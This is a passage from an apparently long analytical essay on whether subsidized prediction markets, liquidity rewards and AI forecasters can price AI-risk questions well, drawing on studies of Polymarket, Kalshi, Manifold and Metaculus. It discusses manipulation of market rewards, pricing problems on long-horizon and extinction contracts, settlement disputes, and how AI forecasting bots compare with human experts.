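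Tetlock's explanation is that traders who post offers don't withdraw them quickly enough. When trades came in rapid succession during an event, the posted offers that others accepted lost more than 1 percent on average. In quiet periods before an event, they earned around 1 percent and kept uninformed orders from distorting the price. Liquidity rewards pay makers to keep their offers posted, which could strengthen both effects. Slow-moving questions about AI risk resemble Tetlock's quiet periods most of the time, but on the day of an accident or a leak, paid makers who react slowly could delay the price's adjustment. His contracts lasted a day, so the study can't show how liquidity affects prices over months.

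Longer markets give more reason for optimism. In Asterisk (2026), Dan Schwarz, who runs the forecasting company FutureSearch and is a former chief technology officer of Metaculus, examined markets on Kalshi and Polymarket from January 2024 to early March 2026. He and his software identified 6,797 that could be useful to people other than bettors, and 5,703 of these had settled. Among markets lasting 90 days or more, about a quarter of the sample, those with more trading were more accurate. He found no statistically significant relationship among shorter markets.

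Most questions about AI risk run for longer than 90 days, so this is the most encouraging result for a sponsor, though it is still a correlation. Questions that attract heavy trading over several months may be ones with plentiful public information, and their prices might have been good anyway. Schwarz also found that extra volume across the exchanges had stopped improving accuracy. The accuracy of useful markets improved until early 2025 and then leveled off, while their median volume fell from $81,000 around the 2024 election to $42,000.

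He suggests two reasons why volume doesn't predict accuracy in short markets. The busiest markets may cover entertaining subjects that attract less-informed traders, and high volume may come from a handful of people betting thousands of dollars each.

At the other extreme, very thin markets have missed important risks. In 2021 Kalshi ran weekly contracts on Covid-19 cases and vaccinations that averaged $8,000 of trading each. According to Schwarz, a week before the Omicron variant hit, one of them gave a 3 percent chance that German cases would exceed 35,000, which they did.

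Qin and Yang (2026), in *Polymarket-v1 Database*, compared the forecast errors of 1,019 settled Polymarket markets, allowing for subject, price and number of trades. Markets with wider spreads had lower errors. They attribute this to selection, since narrow spreads go with popular questions, which attract casual bettors, while specialists dominate the niche questions. This suggests that rewards large enough to make a niche contract popular could change who sets its price, but it doesn't mean that a sponsor should want wide spreads. In the Jesus market, the wallets that arrived the day after the sponsorship had a median paper profit of $7.52, compared with $30.10 for those already there, though part of that gap may exist because the newcomers had held their shares for less time.

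Mancino, Sevim and colleagues (2026), in *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets*, compared prices a week before settlement with the outcomes in 679 of Polymarket's 1,000 biggest markets. In the quarter of markets with the most money, trades and traders, 89 percent of prices were within 25 cents of the outcome, versus 71 percent in the rest. By this measure, any market near 50 cents counts as a failure, even if the question was a toss-up, so the results partly reflect how easy the questions were. The sample also leaves out small markets, which are the ones a sponsor would be subsidizing.

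Heavy trading did not prevent large misses on sudden events. Polymarket's popular contract on whether Khamenei would be out by February 28, 2026 stood at 1.9 cents a week before the deadline, and he was out by then. One such miss doesn't prove that the price was wrong, since events with a 2 percent chance do happen, but a sponsor hoping for early warning of an AI disaster should not assume that money alone will provide it.

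Comparisons between exchanges are weaker evidence because each exchange lists different questions. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) ranks PredictIt ahead of both Kalshi and Polymarket in the 2024 election cycle by the share of markets that did better than chance, although its volume was far lower. Crane and Strumpf found the opposite for the presidential race.

Paying makers could also help some traders at the expense of others. In *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets*, Dalen (2026) simulated 320 markets with various combinations of official market makers, liquidity rewards and automated trading. With at least two of these, the average spread fell from 6.9 to 6.0 cents and depth rose by 32 percent, while forecast error barely changed (the Brier score went from 0.229 to 0.231). Trading costs fell for everyone in calm periods. When news broke, they fell from 10.4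 to 8.9 for traders who behaved as if they were informed, but rose from 11.2 to 11.5 for small, slow traders.

Dalen stresses that he built these patterns into the simulation, so it isn't evidence that they occur in real markets. The concern is still plausible, because professional market makers who protect themselves from fast traders may leave their worst prices for people who arrive late. If those people quit, the market loses the traders whose mistakes help pay for everyone else's research.

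A proper test would give rewards to a random selection of similar markets and compare the accuracy of their prices with that of the rest. Rasooly and Rozzi used random assignment to study price manipulation on Manifold, and the same design would work for rewards. A sponsor with a modest budget might learn more from 50 small subsidies assigned this way than from one large one.

### How people can game the rewards

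Makers earn rewards even for offers that nobody accepts, so their ideal offer scores points and never leads to a trade. Several of Polymarket's rules are meant to limit this. Polymarket checks offers at random moments, so makers can't post them just in time for each check. The two-sided rule stops makers from collecting the full reward by posting offers only on the side that is unlikely to trade. In markets where Polymarket delays incoming trades, an order normally counts only after it has been posted for as long as the delay, so makers can't earn points from offers that others had no chance to accept. But makers can still post offers in quiet hours and cancel them when news is due, so a sponsor who wants a reliable price on the day a laboratory publishes a safety report may find that the depth it paid for has gone.

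Volume is easier to fake than depth. Traders can trade between their own accounts to qualify for rewards or for a free distribution of a new cryptocurrency, and rumors of a Polymarket token have given people there a reason to do this. The Defiant's *Prediction Market Open Interest Crosses $1B as Super Bowl Boosts Bets* cites a warning from the security firm CertiK that artificial trading had reached 60 percent of volume on some platforms when such schemes peaked, though CertiK thought the prices remained reliable. Qin and Yang found slightly less circular trading on Polymarket after it introduced fees in 2026, since fake trades then cost money. A sponsor who judges a subsidy by the volume it produces, as the 2023 organizer did, could pay for trades that contain no information.

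Sponsors can also use rewards to profit from positions they already hold. Capozzalo and Squiffs describe a trader who buys at 50 cents in a thin market, believes the contract is worth 75, and can't find anyone to sell to. The trader sponsors rewards to attract makers, who may bring the price up to 75, and then sells to them. This makes the price more accurate if the trader was right. If the trader was wrong, or only wanted to sell at a better price, the makers are left holding overpriced shares.

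Rewards could also help an AI company that has pushed down the price of a contract on an accident. Polymarket bases rewards on an offer's distance from the current midpoint, so the company could pay makers to post offers around the false price. The extra depth would make that price expensive to move, but it would also let anyone who knew it was too low buy many cheap shares. The scheme would therefore be most likely to work on questions that no informed person was watching.

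## Existing markets on AI outcomes, and what makes AI risk hard to price

In Asterisk, Schwarz counted dozens of AI markets on Kalshi and Polymarket up to March 2026. They had drawn about $25 million, mostly in bets on which company would have the top model at the end of a week or a month. Qin and Yang sorted about a million of Polymarket's ordinary yes-or-no markets by subject and found 483,663 on sport and 3,969 on science and technology.

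Other counts are higher. Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of January* shows $29 million for a single Polymarket event, the January 2026 contest for best model. Of that total, $7.5 million was traded on just one of the event's 25 contracts, the one on Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery. Few people can have expected Meituan to win. Some traders were probably earning a fraction of a cent on each near-certain No share, and others may have traded for rewards, so volume is a poor measure of how much forecasting took place.

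### What the exchanges list

The table groups the markets into contests between companies, business news, and law. The figures for January and April come from Accrue and from Orrery's *AI prediction markets*. The figures on Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, come from Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*. The cryptocurrency wallet Solflare lists contracts that appear to be Kalshi's. Quiver Quantitative, a financial data site, followed Kalshi's contract on regulation. A LessWrong post from March 2026, *PSA predictions markets often have very low liquidity*, describes the markets on whether the US defense secretary would ban Claude.

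| Kind | Question | Exchange and date | Trading and depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which company leads | Best AI model, end of January | Polymarket, January 2026 | $29.0 million traded |
| Which company leads | OpenAI has the best model, end of April | Polymarket, April 2026 | $307,100 traded in a day, $45,800 of liquidity |
| Business | Anthropic's value when it lists its shares | Polymarket, early November 2026 | $319,365 traded, 5.6-cent spread on the leading answer |
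| Business | When will OpenAI achieve AGI? | Apparently Kalshi, January 2026 | $507,250 traded |
| Law | *The New York Times* wins its suit against OpenAI | Apparently Kalshi, January 2026 | $40,170 traded |
| Law | A federal law regulating AI by the end of 2025 | Kalshi, late 2025 | 93,613 contracts traded, 26,629 still open |
| Law | Defense secretary bans Claude by March 31 | Kalshi and Polymarket, February 2026 | Spread of about 40 cents on Kalshi; $1,000 moved Polymarket's price about 20 points |

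(AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can.)

When the date is far off, little money is traded on which company will have the best AI model. In July 2026, according to Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December*, traders had put $1,400 into Google's contract, $194 into OpenAI's and nothing into DeepSeek's. The site also showed a price of 50 cents for "Company B", a placeholder nobody had traded. Polymarket's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model by December 31?* had drawn $14,247 by May, spread over more than a dozen companies.

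Schwarz thinks the AI markets aren't good enough to help anyone choose a model, a supplier or a regulation. He criticizes Kalshi's "Best AIs this week?" for covering too short a period and for settling on Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. He says AI experts don't consider Arena a credible measure. Polymarket's January contest used the same leaderboard and broke ties alphabetically, so Google would have beaten xAI in a tie. *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026) reported that in mid-October Polymarket gave Google a 70 percent chance of leading at the end of the month, Anthropic 23 percent and OpenAI less than 1 percent.

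Even with a better source of results, a market can leave out possible winners. On Kalshi, traders can bet on which company will top the LiveBench coding table on December 31, 2026. LiveBench is a test of AI models with regularly rewritten questions. According to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), Kalshi lists nine companies, and all nine contracts pay nothing if some other company wins. A company without a contract already held fifth place in August. An eight-member panel gave an unlisted winner a 9.5 percent chance. It gave Anthropic a 35 percent chance, while traders were bidding almost 60 cents for Anthropic's contract.

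Few contracts cover AI safety. Cairn Wiki's *Kalshi* describes a few markets on the exchange about pauses in AI research and regulation, all at low probabilities. The 2025 contract on regulation made Quiver Quantitative's list of Kalshi's hottest markets on a day when 9,330 contracts traded, which could pay out at most $9,330 in total. Questions about accidents, dangerous capabilities or loss of control are mostly on Manifold, where members write their own questions, or Metaculus, which scores forecasts and takes no bets.

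### A few hundred dollars

In early March 2026 Scott Alexander quoted a Polymarket price of about 90 percent that Anthropic would reach a valuation of $500 billion. According to a LessWrong post that examined the order book, a trade of $59 would have moved the price from 90 to 75 percent, or one of about $370 if offers on the Yes side are counted. A logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) with a *b* of about $2,000 gives the same depth, and a sponsor who opened one at 50 percent could lose at most $1,400. Alexander also cited a Manifold market, which had almost no activity from March 9 to 15.

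He had quoted a third price, for a contract on the small exchange Ventuals that tracks the value of Anthropic's shares. It fell from $530 to $480 on a piece of news and recovered within four days, on about $600,000 of trading. The post estimated that one person selling $40,000 could have caused a fall of that size. A good trader who saw that the news didn't matter would have made about $1,875.

Commenters objected that a snapshot of the order book shows only what it costs to move a price for a moment. One calculated that $500 would push Kalshi's contract on colonizing Mars by 2050 up to 85 percent, and guessed that keeping it there for more than a few hours would cost millions. That is probably right for a price that absurd, but the objection is weaker for a push from 3 to 6 percent, because 6 percent looks plausible to anyone who hasn't studied the question. Rasooly and Rozzi found that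 such small pushes on Manifold lasted for weeks.

The gap between buying and selling prices can by itself change the probability a reader takes from a market. In early November, the leading answer on Anthropic's listing cost 68.3 cents to buy and sold for 62.7. Polymarket's page showed its chance as 65.5 percent in one place, 62.8 in another and 68 in a third. Buying Yes on all eight answers, one of which has to be right, would have cost $1.14 and returned $1.

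People who quote prices on AI contracts seldom mention how much money is behind them. In October, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) told investors that the figure carried weight because it reflected actual dollars at risk, but did not give the amount. The newsletter Whirligig Bear suggests publishing trading volume along with the amount on offer within 5 cents of the midpoint, averaged over hourly samples for a day. Few AI contracts would look liquid by these measures. Contracts on financial events have the same problem. Baird-Remba (2026), in *Liquidity on Kalshi, Polymarket ‘too thin’ for institutional use*, reports that patchy trading in them lets orders move prices too far.

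### Five years without interest

More money would deepen these markets, but it wouldn't by itself make long-range prices accurate. Suppose everyone knows that the true chance of an AI catastrophe within five years is 3 percent, stakes on the exchange earn nothing, and money elsewhere earns 4 percent a year. A dollar invested elsewhere grows to about $1.22 in five years. A Yes share will pay 3 cents on average in five years, which is worth 2.5 cents today, so nobody buys Yes above 2.5 cents. A No share will pay 97 cents on average, which is worth 79.7 cents today. Nobody buys No for more than that, so nobody pushes the price of Yes down once it is below 20.3 cents.

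Anywhere between 2.5 and 20 cents, then, the price can sit still although every trader knows it is wrong. In general, a contract with true probability *p* attracts no corrections between

*p* / *G* and 1 − (1 − *p*) / *G*

where *G* is what a dollar invested elsewhere grows to by the settlement date. The table gives this range for several horizons at 4 percent.

| Time to settlement | True chance 0.1% | True chance 3% | True chance 50% |
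|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.1¢ to 0.4¢ | 3.0¢ to 3.3¢ | 49.8¢ to 50.2¢ |
| 1 year | 0.1¢ to 3.9¢ | 2.9¢ to 6.7¢ | 48.1¢ to 51.9¢ |
| 5 years | 0.1¢ to 17.9¢ | 2.5¢ to 20.3¢ | 41.1¢ to 58.9¢ |
| 10 years | 0.1¢ to 32.5¢ | 2.0¢ to 34.5¢ | 33.8¢ to 66.2¢ |

With five years to go, a price of 10 cents is compatible with any risk from zero to 12 percent. The top of the range also falls as the date approaches. A price that fell with it, from 20 cents to 7 over four years, would look on a chart like steadily falling risk, even if only the time remaining had changed.

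Traders can sell early, so some will buy No at 85 cents hoping that the price of Yes soon falls. They are betting on other traders' behavior, which has little to do with AI. A market scoring rule leaves the same gap between the forecast and the true probability, because traders must deposit whatever they could lose. If a sponsor opened the forecast at 30 percent, traders who knew the true probability would lower it only to about 20 percent.

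Polymarket addresses this directly by paying interest on some long-term positions. blocmates' *Polymarket Introduces 4% Annualized Yield for Long-Term Market Positions* (2025) describes the scheme. Polymarket samples accounts at a random moment each hour, values their Yes and No shares at the midpoint, and pays interest daily from its own treasury. A position worth $20,400 earns about 9 cents an hour. If the rate matched what traders could earn elsewhere, the range would close and the price would return to 3 cents.

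Paying interest on traders' positions is only a partial remedy. Polymarket launched these payments for selected political questions, such as the 2028 presidential election and who will lead Russia or China, and blocmates names no AI market among them. The company can also lower or cap the rate at any time. If traders could earn 5 percent elsewhere and expected 4 percent from Polymarket, a Yes share in a five-year market on a 3 percent risk could still trade anywhere from about 3 to 8 cents. But the interest would cost a sponsor little. Each pair of Yes and No shares ties up $1, so paying 4 percent a year on 100,000 pairs for five years costs about $20,000.

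A commenter on the essay *Don't interpret prediction market prices as probabilities* asks why traders have to put up their whole stake. In futures markets, they deposit a fraction and add to it whenever the price moves against them. That works when prices move gradually. A contract on an AI disaster could go from 3 cents to a dollar in an hour, and a seller who had received 3 cents and deposited 10 would still owe 87 cents in the middle of the disaster.

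Selling Yes shares on rare events ties up the most money. Li, Chaliasos and Xu (2026) note in *A Portfolio Underwriting AMM for Tail Liquidity in Rare-Event Prediction Markets* that selling a claim at 5 cents locks up 95 cents. They found that in 93 percent of Polymarket's active markets with one side below 5 cents, a buyer of 100,000 shares on that side could not fill the order below twice the midpoint.

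The paper proposes a system that works like an insurance company. One shared reserve backs Yes shares on many rare events, on the assumption that few of them will happen together. With 100 independent events that each have a 2 percent probability, a dollar of reserve backs about $55 of claims, whereas a seller who must always be able to pay in full can back only about $1. The paper finds that this gain depends on how rarely the events coincide, which makes the system a poor fit for AI risk. A model that escaped its developer's control could trigger a dozen contracts in the same week. If the claims exceed the premiums and the reserve, winners' payouts are reduced proportionally. Someone must also supply the joint probabilities in advance, but those are what a sponsor of AI-risk markets would be paying to learn.

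### Contracts that pay nobody

Paying interest to traders can't fix a market on human extinction, because anyone who correctly bets on extinction will never collect. *Prediction Markets are Somewhat Overrated Within EA*, an essay from the effective altruism movement, makes this point about the question "Will an unaligned AGI kill all humans by 2050?" and concludes that prices will be biased toward survival.

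In a market on human extinction, a Yes share pays $1 only if nobody is left to spend it, so it is worth nothing to hold, whether the risk is 0.1 percent or 50 percent. A No share pays $1 whenever anyone is left to be paid. An optimist and a pessimist therefore agree on what each share is worth, and their trades can't reveal which of them is right. Someone might still buy Yes to resell it or to make a point, but the price would then reflect enthusiasm for the shares rather than the risk of extinction.

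Subsidizing a contract on extinction does not correct its price. In the earlier LMSR, which opened at 2 percent with a *b* of $1,000, the researcher who correctly raised the price to 4 percent stood to win $693 if the event happened and lose $21 if it didn't. If the event is extinction, nobody can use the $693. Pushing the price to zero earns $20 if humanity survives, and the loss doesn't matter if it doesn't. Anyone who wants money therefore has a reason to push the price to zero, even if they are terrified of AI. Raising *b* tenfold increases their profit from doing so to $202.

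A catastrophe that leaves survivors distorts the price less than extinction would. Suppose the risk is 10 percent and a dollar afterward would buy a fifth of what it buys now. A Yes share is then worth buying only below 2.2 cents, so anyone who read the price as a probability would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than four. The price could instead overstate the risk if people expected to need cash badly after the catastrophe and expected the exchange to still pay out.

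Private bets can get around the problem by paying the pessimist first. An optimist hands over $1,000 now, and the pessimist repays it with interest in five years if people are still around. At 4 percent annual interest, the repayment would be $1,217. A pessimist who thinks there is a 20 percent chance that nobody will be around by then might agree to repay $1,521, and the extra interest reflects how worried the pessimist is. But the optimist has to trust the pessimist to pay. An exchange guarantees payment by holding both sides' stakes, but then the pessimist can't spend the money before the bet settles.

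### Questions without a clean answer

No official body will announce on a set date whether AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Even questions about ordinary events can be hard to settle. According to Astral Codex Ten, a staff member at Kalshi decides how a question settles, while Polymarket leaves disputes to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, who lose some of their coins to the majority if they vote with the minority. Traders bet more than $100 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit, and the voters changed sides several times on whether one jacket counted. In January 2026 US forces bombed Venezuela and captured its president, and Polymarket ruled that this was not an invasion under its definition.

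The price on a loosely worded question combines the probability of an event with the probability that the judges will count it. If a serious accident has a 10 percent chance of happening, and the judges would blame the AI system in 40 percent of those cases, a Yes share that pays $1 is worth 4 cents. Traders can profit by learning how the judges think instead of learning about AI. Kalshi's old contract on regulation covered any law limiting how people can use AI. That arguably includes a ban on AI-made sexual images, which has little to do with the dangers most sponsors would care about.

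Precise rules have a different weakness, because they depend on a source that someone may be able to change. One Polymarket contract asked whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad and relied on maps by the Institute for the Study of War. A few hours before settlement, someone altered the map to show a Russian advance that had not happened. Polymarket paid out on Yes, and the advance then disappeared from the map. The institute called the change unapproved and fired an employee. A contract on AI incidents that relied on a small public database would be just as vulnerable to tampering.

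Legislators may also ban contracts on some of the clearest questions. In November the US Senate passed the DEATH BETS Act, which would bar contracts tied to terrorism, assassination, war, US military operations or an individual's death. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill as Democrats turn up heat*, calls it the first bill aimed at the industry to pass either chamber of Congress. If it had become law, a contract on a terrorist attack with an AI-designed pathogen would almost certainly be illegal, while one on a laboratory accident might not be.

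### Betting on early signs

The usual way around all three obstacles is to ask about smaller, nearer events, such as whether a government institute will report by next June that a model helps novices make a pathogen, or whether a developer will disclose that a model disabled its own monitoring. Such questions settle within months, pay out while money still has value, and have answers that people can look up.

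A market on a warning sign can estimate how likely the sign is, but people must judge for themselves how strongly it predicts a catastrophe. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 3 percent, and the sign would appear in 60 percent of the cases that lead to one and 20 percent of the cases that don't. The sign then has a 21 percent chance of appearing, and if it does, the risk rises to 8.5 percent. If new information pushes the price of the sign from 21 to 40 cents, the implied risk of catastrophe rises only from 3 to 4.3 percent. Someone who thinks the sign is equally likely with or without a catastrophe would not change their estimate of the risk.

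Companies also control many of the signs of AI risk. Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, once ended an earnings call by reading out the words that people had bet he might say. An AI developer could just as easily choose the wording or date of a safety report. Schwarz found 2,821 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket that track risks, with a median volume of $82,000. He thinks they monitor dangers already in the news, and he sees no evidence that they detect new ones. This suggests that their prices are useful once a story is big enough to attract traders.

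### Platforms without cash stakes

Metaculus forecasters don't stake money, so long-term questions don't tie up their funds. A forecaster who enters 3 percent on a question about 2031 gives up nothing and has no reason to leave a wrong number in place. The site can also host questions about human extinction, and has long done so. But forecasters can't expect a payment there either, so their only incentive is the wish to be right.

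*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) shows that a forecaster who wants a low average Brier score should skip hard questions, even when they know the exact probability. Someone with an average of 0.16 should avoid every question whose true probability is between 20 and 80 percent, because even a perfect forecast there has an expected score above 0.16. Questions on unlikely disasters, by contrast, easily improve an average. Forecasting 1 percent when the true probability is 3 percent worsens the expected score by only 0.0004, so few forecasters have a reason to work out which is right.

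Manifold's play currency gives people something to lose, and its members can ask about anything. Commenters on the LessWrong post defended it with the site's own statistics, which show good calibration and little gain in accuracy beyond 10 to 20 traders. One compared it to online chess, where people try hard without prizes. Scott Alexander spent about $2 worth of play money in an experiment to push a market from 4 to 95 percent, and other traders restored the price within 40 minutes. Play money still has an opportunity cost, since a member who ties it up until 2031 can't bet it on anything else.

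*Prediction Markets are Somewhat Overrated Within EA* gives the example of a pandemic that kills more than a million people before 2030. Whether the chance is 5 percent or 0.05 percent matters a great deal, but few people will tie up money for years to correct the market price. Metaculus avoids this problem because its forecasters don't bet money. Schwarz says that it has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years with minimal effect on institutions, so institutions may ignore even good, free forecasts.

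### Settling a question against other forecasts

If nobody can check the answer in time, a sponsor can instead pay forecasters for agreeing with a better forecast. The simplest version is a contract that pays according to the estimate a named panel of experts will give a year from now. Traders are paid in a year, before any extinction in 2031, and the shorter wait means a 3 percent risk could be priced between 2.9 and 6.7 cents instead of between 2.5 and 20. Astral Codex Ten proposed a similar market for another purpose, in which people bet on what a second market's price will be on the eve of an election. Traders in the panel contract have to predict the panel's estimate, so correcting a common misconception today loses money if the panel will share it next year.

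Reciprocal scoring has two groups of forecasters predict each other's answers. Each person scores better the closer they come to the other group's typical forecast. The hope is that the truth is the easiest answer for strangers to agree on. The method probably works best when both groups can read the same evidence. An employee who knows that a laboratory has hidden a bad test result gains nothing by using that knowledge, because the other group's forecasts won't reflect it.

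Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, let forecasters see and build on each other's work. People change a shared forecast one at a time, as in a market scoring rule. After every change the market may close, with a fixed small probability, so if that is 2 percent, it lasts 50 forecasts on average. The last forecast then stands in for the truth. Someone who moved the forecast from *p*(old) to *p*(new) receives

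*b* × [ *r* ln(*p*(new)/*p*(old)) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *p*(new))/(1 − *p*(old))) ]

where *r* is the last forecast. The final few people get a flat fee instead. Because the closing time is random, nobody knows while forecasting whether they are among them.

This would suit rare risks well if it worked. With a *b* of $1,000, a researcher who correctly moves the forecast from 2 to 4 percent has a 4 percent chance of winning $693 under the ordinary rule and a 96 percent chance of losing $21. Under this one, if later forecasters are convinced and the market closes at 4 percent, the researcher gets $7.93, which is the average payment under the ordinary rule. If they move the forecast back to 2 percent, the researcher loses $6.34.

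Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium, but their proof needs strong assumptions. The forecasters must share a prior, be risk-neutral and fully rational, and know this about one another. Their information must consist of independent readings of the same fact, as with the customers who had broken products, and there must be plenty of informed people. AI risk probably meets none of these conditions. Srinivasan and colleagues also warn that forecasts of extreme outcomes may be hard to elicit, with catastrophic consequences for anyone who relies on them.

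The final forecast is not checked against anything outside the market. If the first person moved the forecast in the example from 2 to 90 percent and everyone after that agreed, the first person would collect $3,198, about 400 times the payment for the honest correction. The scheme discourages empty agreement by paying nothing to people who only copy, but a group could get around this by taking turns going first in several markets. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls such a market a "bubble without a fundamental value" and expresses doubt that it will work.

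A 2019 project ran a market on which scientific findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the experiments, and the market got 75 percent of them right. The repeat experiments took much longer than planned, so the organizers paid traders according to the final prices. But the traders had bet in the belief that real results would decide their winnings, so the project doesn't show that a market works when traders know they will be paid according to prices. Srinivasan and colleagues say that methods that pay people according to other people's opinions have had few tests so far, with mixed results that depend on details such as how much effort people make. For questions about AI that nobody will be able to settle for decades, there is almost no record of what people do when they know that only other people's opinions will decide their pay.

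## How well AI agents gather information into a price

The subsidies in the earlier examples are large mainly because the research they pay for is expensive. An AI forecaster, meaning a language model that estimates probabilities, usually with search and other tools, can do much of that research for a few dollars. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial in July 2026. Scott Alexander asked the system from FutureSearch, Schwarz's company, whether the rate of respiratory infections such as colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It took five minutes and cost $8 to estimate a 7 percent chance, citing 212 sources. A rival system from the startup Preseen estimated 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster (one of the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments) said 5 to 10 percent. Hiring a team of superforecasters would have cost tens of thousands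 of dollars and taken weeks.

### What cheap research does to the subsidy

In the earlier example, a sponsor who wanted an LMSR to cover $5,000 of research into a 2 percent risk had to be able to lose $2.5 million. If the research costs $8, the same calculation gives a maximum loss of about $3,900.

| Correct change | Sponsor's maximum loss, research costs $5,000 | Research costs $8 | Research costs $8, and 1 forecast in 20 finds an error |
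|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | $172,000 | $275 | $5,500 |
| 10% to 15% | $941,000 | $1,500 | $30,000 |
| 2% to 4% | $2.5 million | $3,900 | $79,000 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | $89 million | $143,000 | $2.9 million |

The last column is more realistic because most forecasts will confirm the price and earn nothing. The profit from the one forecast in 20 that corrects the price has to cover the cost of the other 19. A foundation could still afford a market on a 2 percent risk, but a market on a one-in-a-thousand risk remains expensive.

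A smaller subsidy also makes the bet easier to accept. In the $2.5 million market, the researcher had to stake $13,000. With a *b* of about $1,000, the stake is $21, and an AI trader can spread such bets over hundreds of markets.

The disadvantage is that a manipulator can move the price just as cheaply. But if one pushes the forecast down to 2 percent, whoever moves it back to the correct 4 percent earns about $8 on average, and an AI trader that has already made its forecast can do so at almost no cost. On Manifold, where Rasooly and Rozzi's pushes lasted for weeks, the same correction earned about 10 cents.

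Some markets could operate without a sponsor. By the earlier rough arithmetic, bettors' losses on an average House race on Kalshi would pay for 11 forecasts at $8 each, and losses on an average technology market on Polymarket would pay for 68.

Grossman and Stiglitz's formula supports the same conclusion. In the earlier example, where the price revealed 78 percent of the research findings, making research a hundred times cheaper raises that share to 99.8 percent. But in their model, trading also disappears when everyone can afford the same research, which is a reason to keep some subsidy.

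Near 50 percent, research has to become a hundred times cheaper to make the error that traders leave uncorrected ten times smaller, because the average payment for a correction grows with the square of the error. With a *b* of $1,000, an $8 forecast pays for itself only if the price is off by at least 6 points or so. For an 8-cent forecast, the threshold is about 0.6 points.

Trading costs limit how accurate prices on an exchange can become. Kalshi's fee for accepting an offer at 50 cents is about 1.75 cents, according to *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026), so even a trader with free research would ignore a smaller error. Cheaper research also doesn't shorten the wait for payment, so prices on distant questions can still be far off.

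### AI forecasters against experts

These savings matter only if an $8 forecast is about as good as the expensive one. The most recent comparison with paid experts is *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 1, 2026), which tested a team of the ten best bots in a Metaculus tournament against ten of the site's professional forecasters. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain. They had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

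Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Most bots were much worse than the leading ones. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points per question, so a sponsor can't assume that any given AI trader will be good. Differences in how bots search the web may matter less than people expect. In the spring tournament, which had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, Metaculus ran eleven bots on the same model with different search tools and couldn't distinguish the differences in their scores from luck.

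Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to both people and machines. Preseen's system came third in spring 2026, behind two humans. De Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on August 20, with the summer contest still running, another Preseen bot was in first place and AI systems held five of the top ten places. Luck plays a large part in these rankings. Only two of the people in the spring's top ten were in the summer top ten when Alexander checked the standings in July.

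ForecastBench, a continuously updated test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. In October 2025 superforecasters led by 0.017 on the Brier score, according to the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. By July 2026 the institute could no longer statistically separate the best systems from superforecasters, according to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the median superforecaster on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. However, the comparison relies on aging human forecasts, made in 2024 on different questions, and the institute adjusts for difficulty statistically. It planned a new human round for the fall of 2026.

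### AI forecasters against prices

The evidence is less favorable on whether AI traders can improve on an existing price, which matters to anyone deciding whether to subsidize them. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by August 11, 2026, and on market questions it showed them the current price. *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis (Dominus 2026), finds that 442 of them scored worse than that price and that none demonstrably beat it after allowing for the number of tests. The two that came closest were a version of Cassi's system and the median superforecaster. AI and superforecasters may therefore perform similarly on these questions largely because both started from a good price.

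The Financial Times got a similar result when it compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. The AI matched the market but did not beat it, according to Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*. Good Judgment has an interest in the comparison because it sells forecasts by human superforecasters, but the finding is unsurprising, since traders have put enormous sums into predicting interest rates and left little for anyone to add.

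Questions about AI risk seldom have such a price. On Kalshi's thinly traded House races in 2024, a free statistical model beat the market by a wide margin. AI forecasters can help most in markets like those, where nobody has yet researched the question. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by adding AI traders to a random selection of neglected markets and comparing their prices with those in the rest.

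Showing that an AI forecaster beats the market on rare events would take a long record. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, calculate that it takes about 350 settled predictions to detect a Brier score 0.02 better than the market's, and about four times as many to detect an advantage of 0.01. If a forecaster correctly says 4 percent where the market says 2, the advantage is only 0.0004. Showing that this advantage is real would take 2,400 to 3,000 settled questions of that kind, about a hundred of which would have to come true, and no forecaster, human or machine, will build up such a record on AI disasters.

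Forecasters also do poorly on questions about AI itself. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, wrote in November that the best humans and machines had underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. That summer they had put a 5 percent chance on AI solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous math problems, before the year ended, and AI solved one in September. Some experts Alexander consulted don't think AI questions pose a special problem. One such miss could be luck, but repeated misses in the same direction are harder to explain that way.

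AI systems are also weak on conditional questions, which matter to a sponsor who wants to know how a law would change the chance of an accident. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did much worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts told Alexander that the systems had probably improved since but were still behind top superforecasters.

### AI traders with real money

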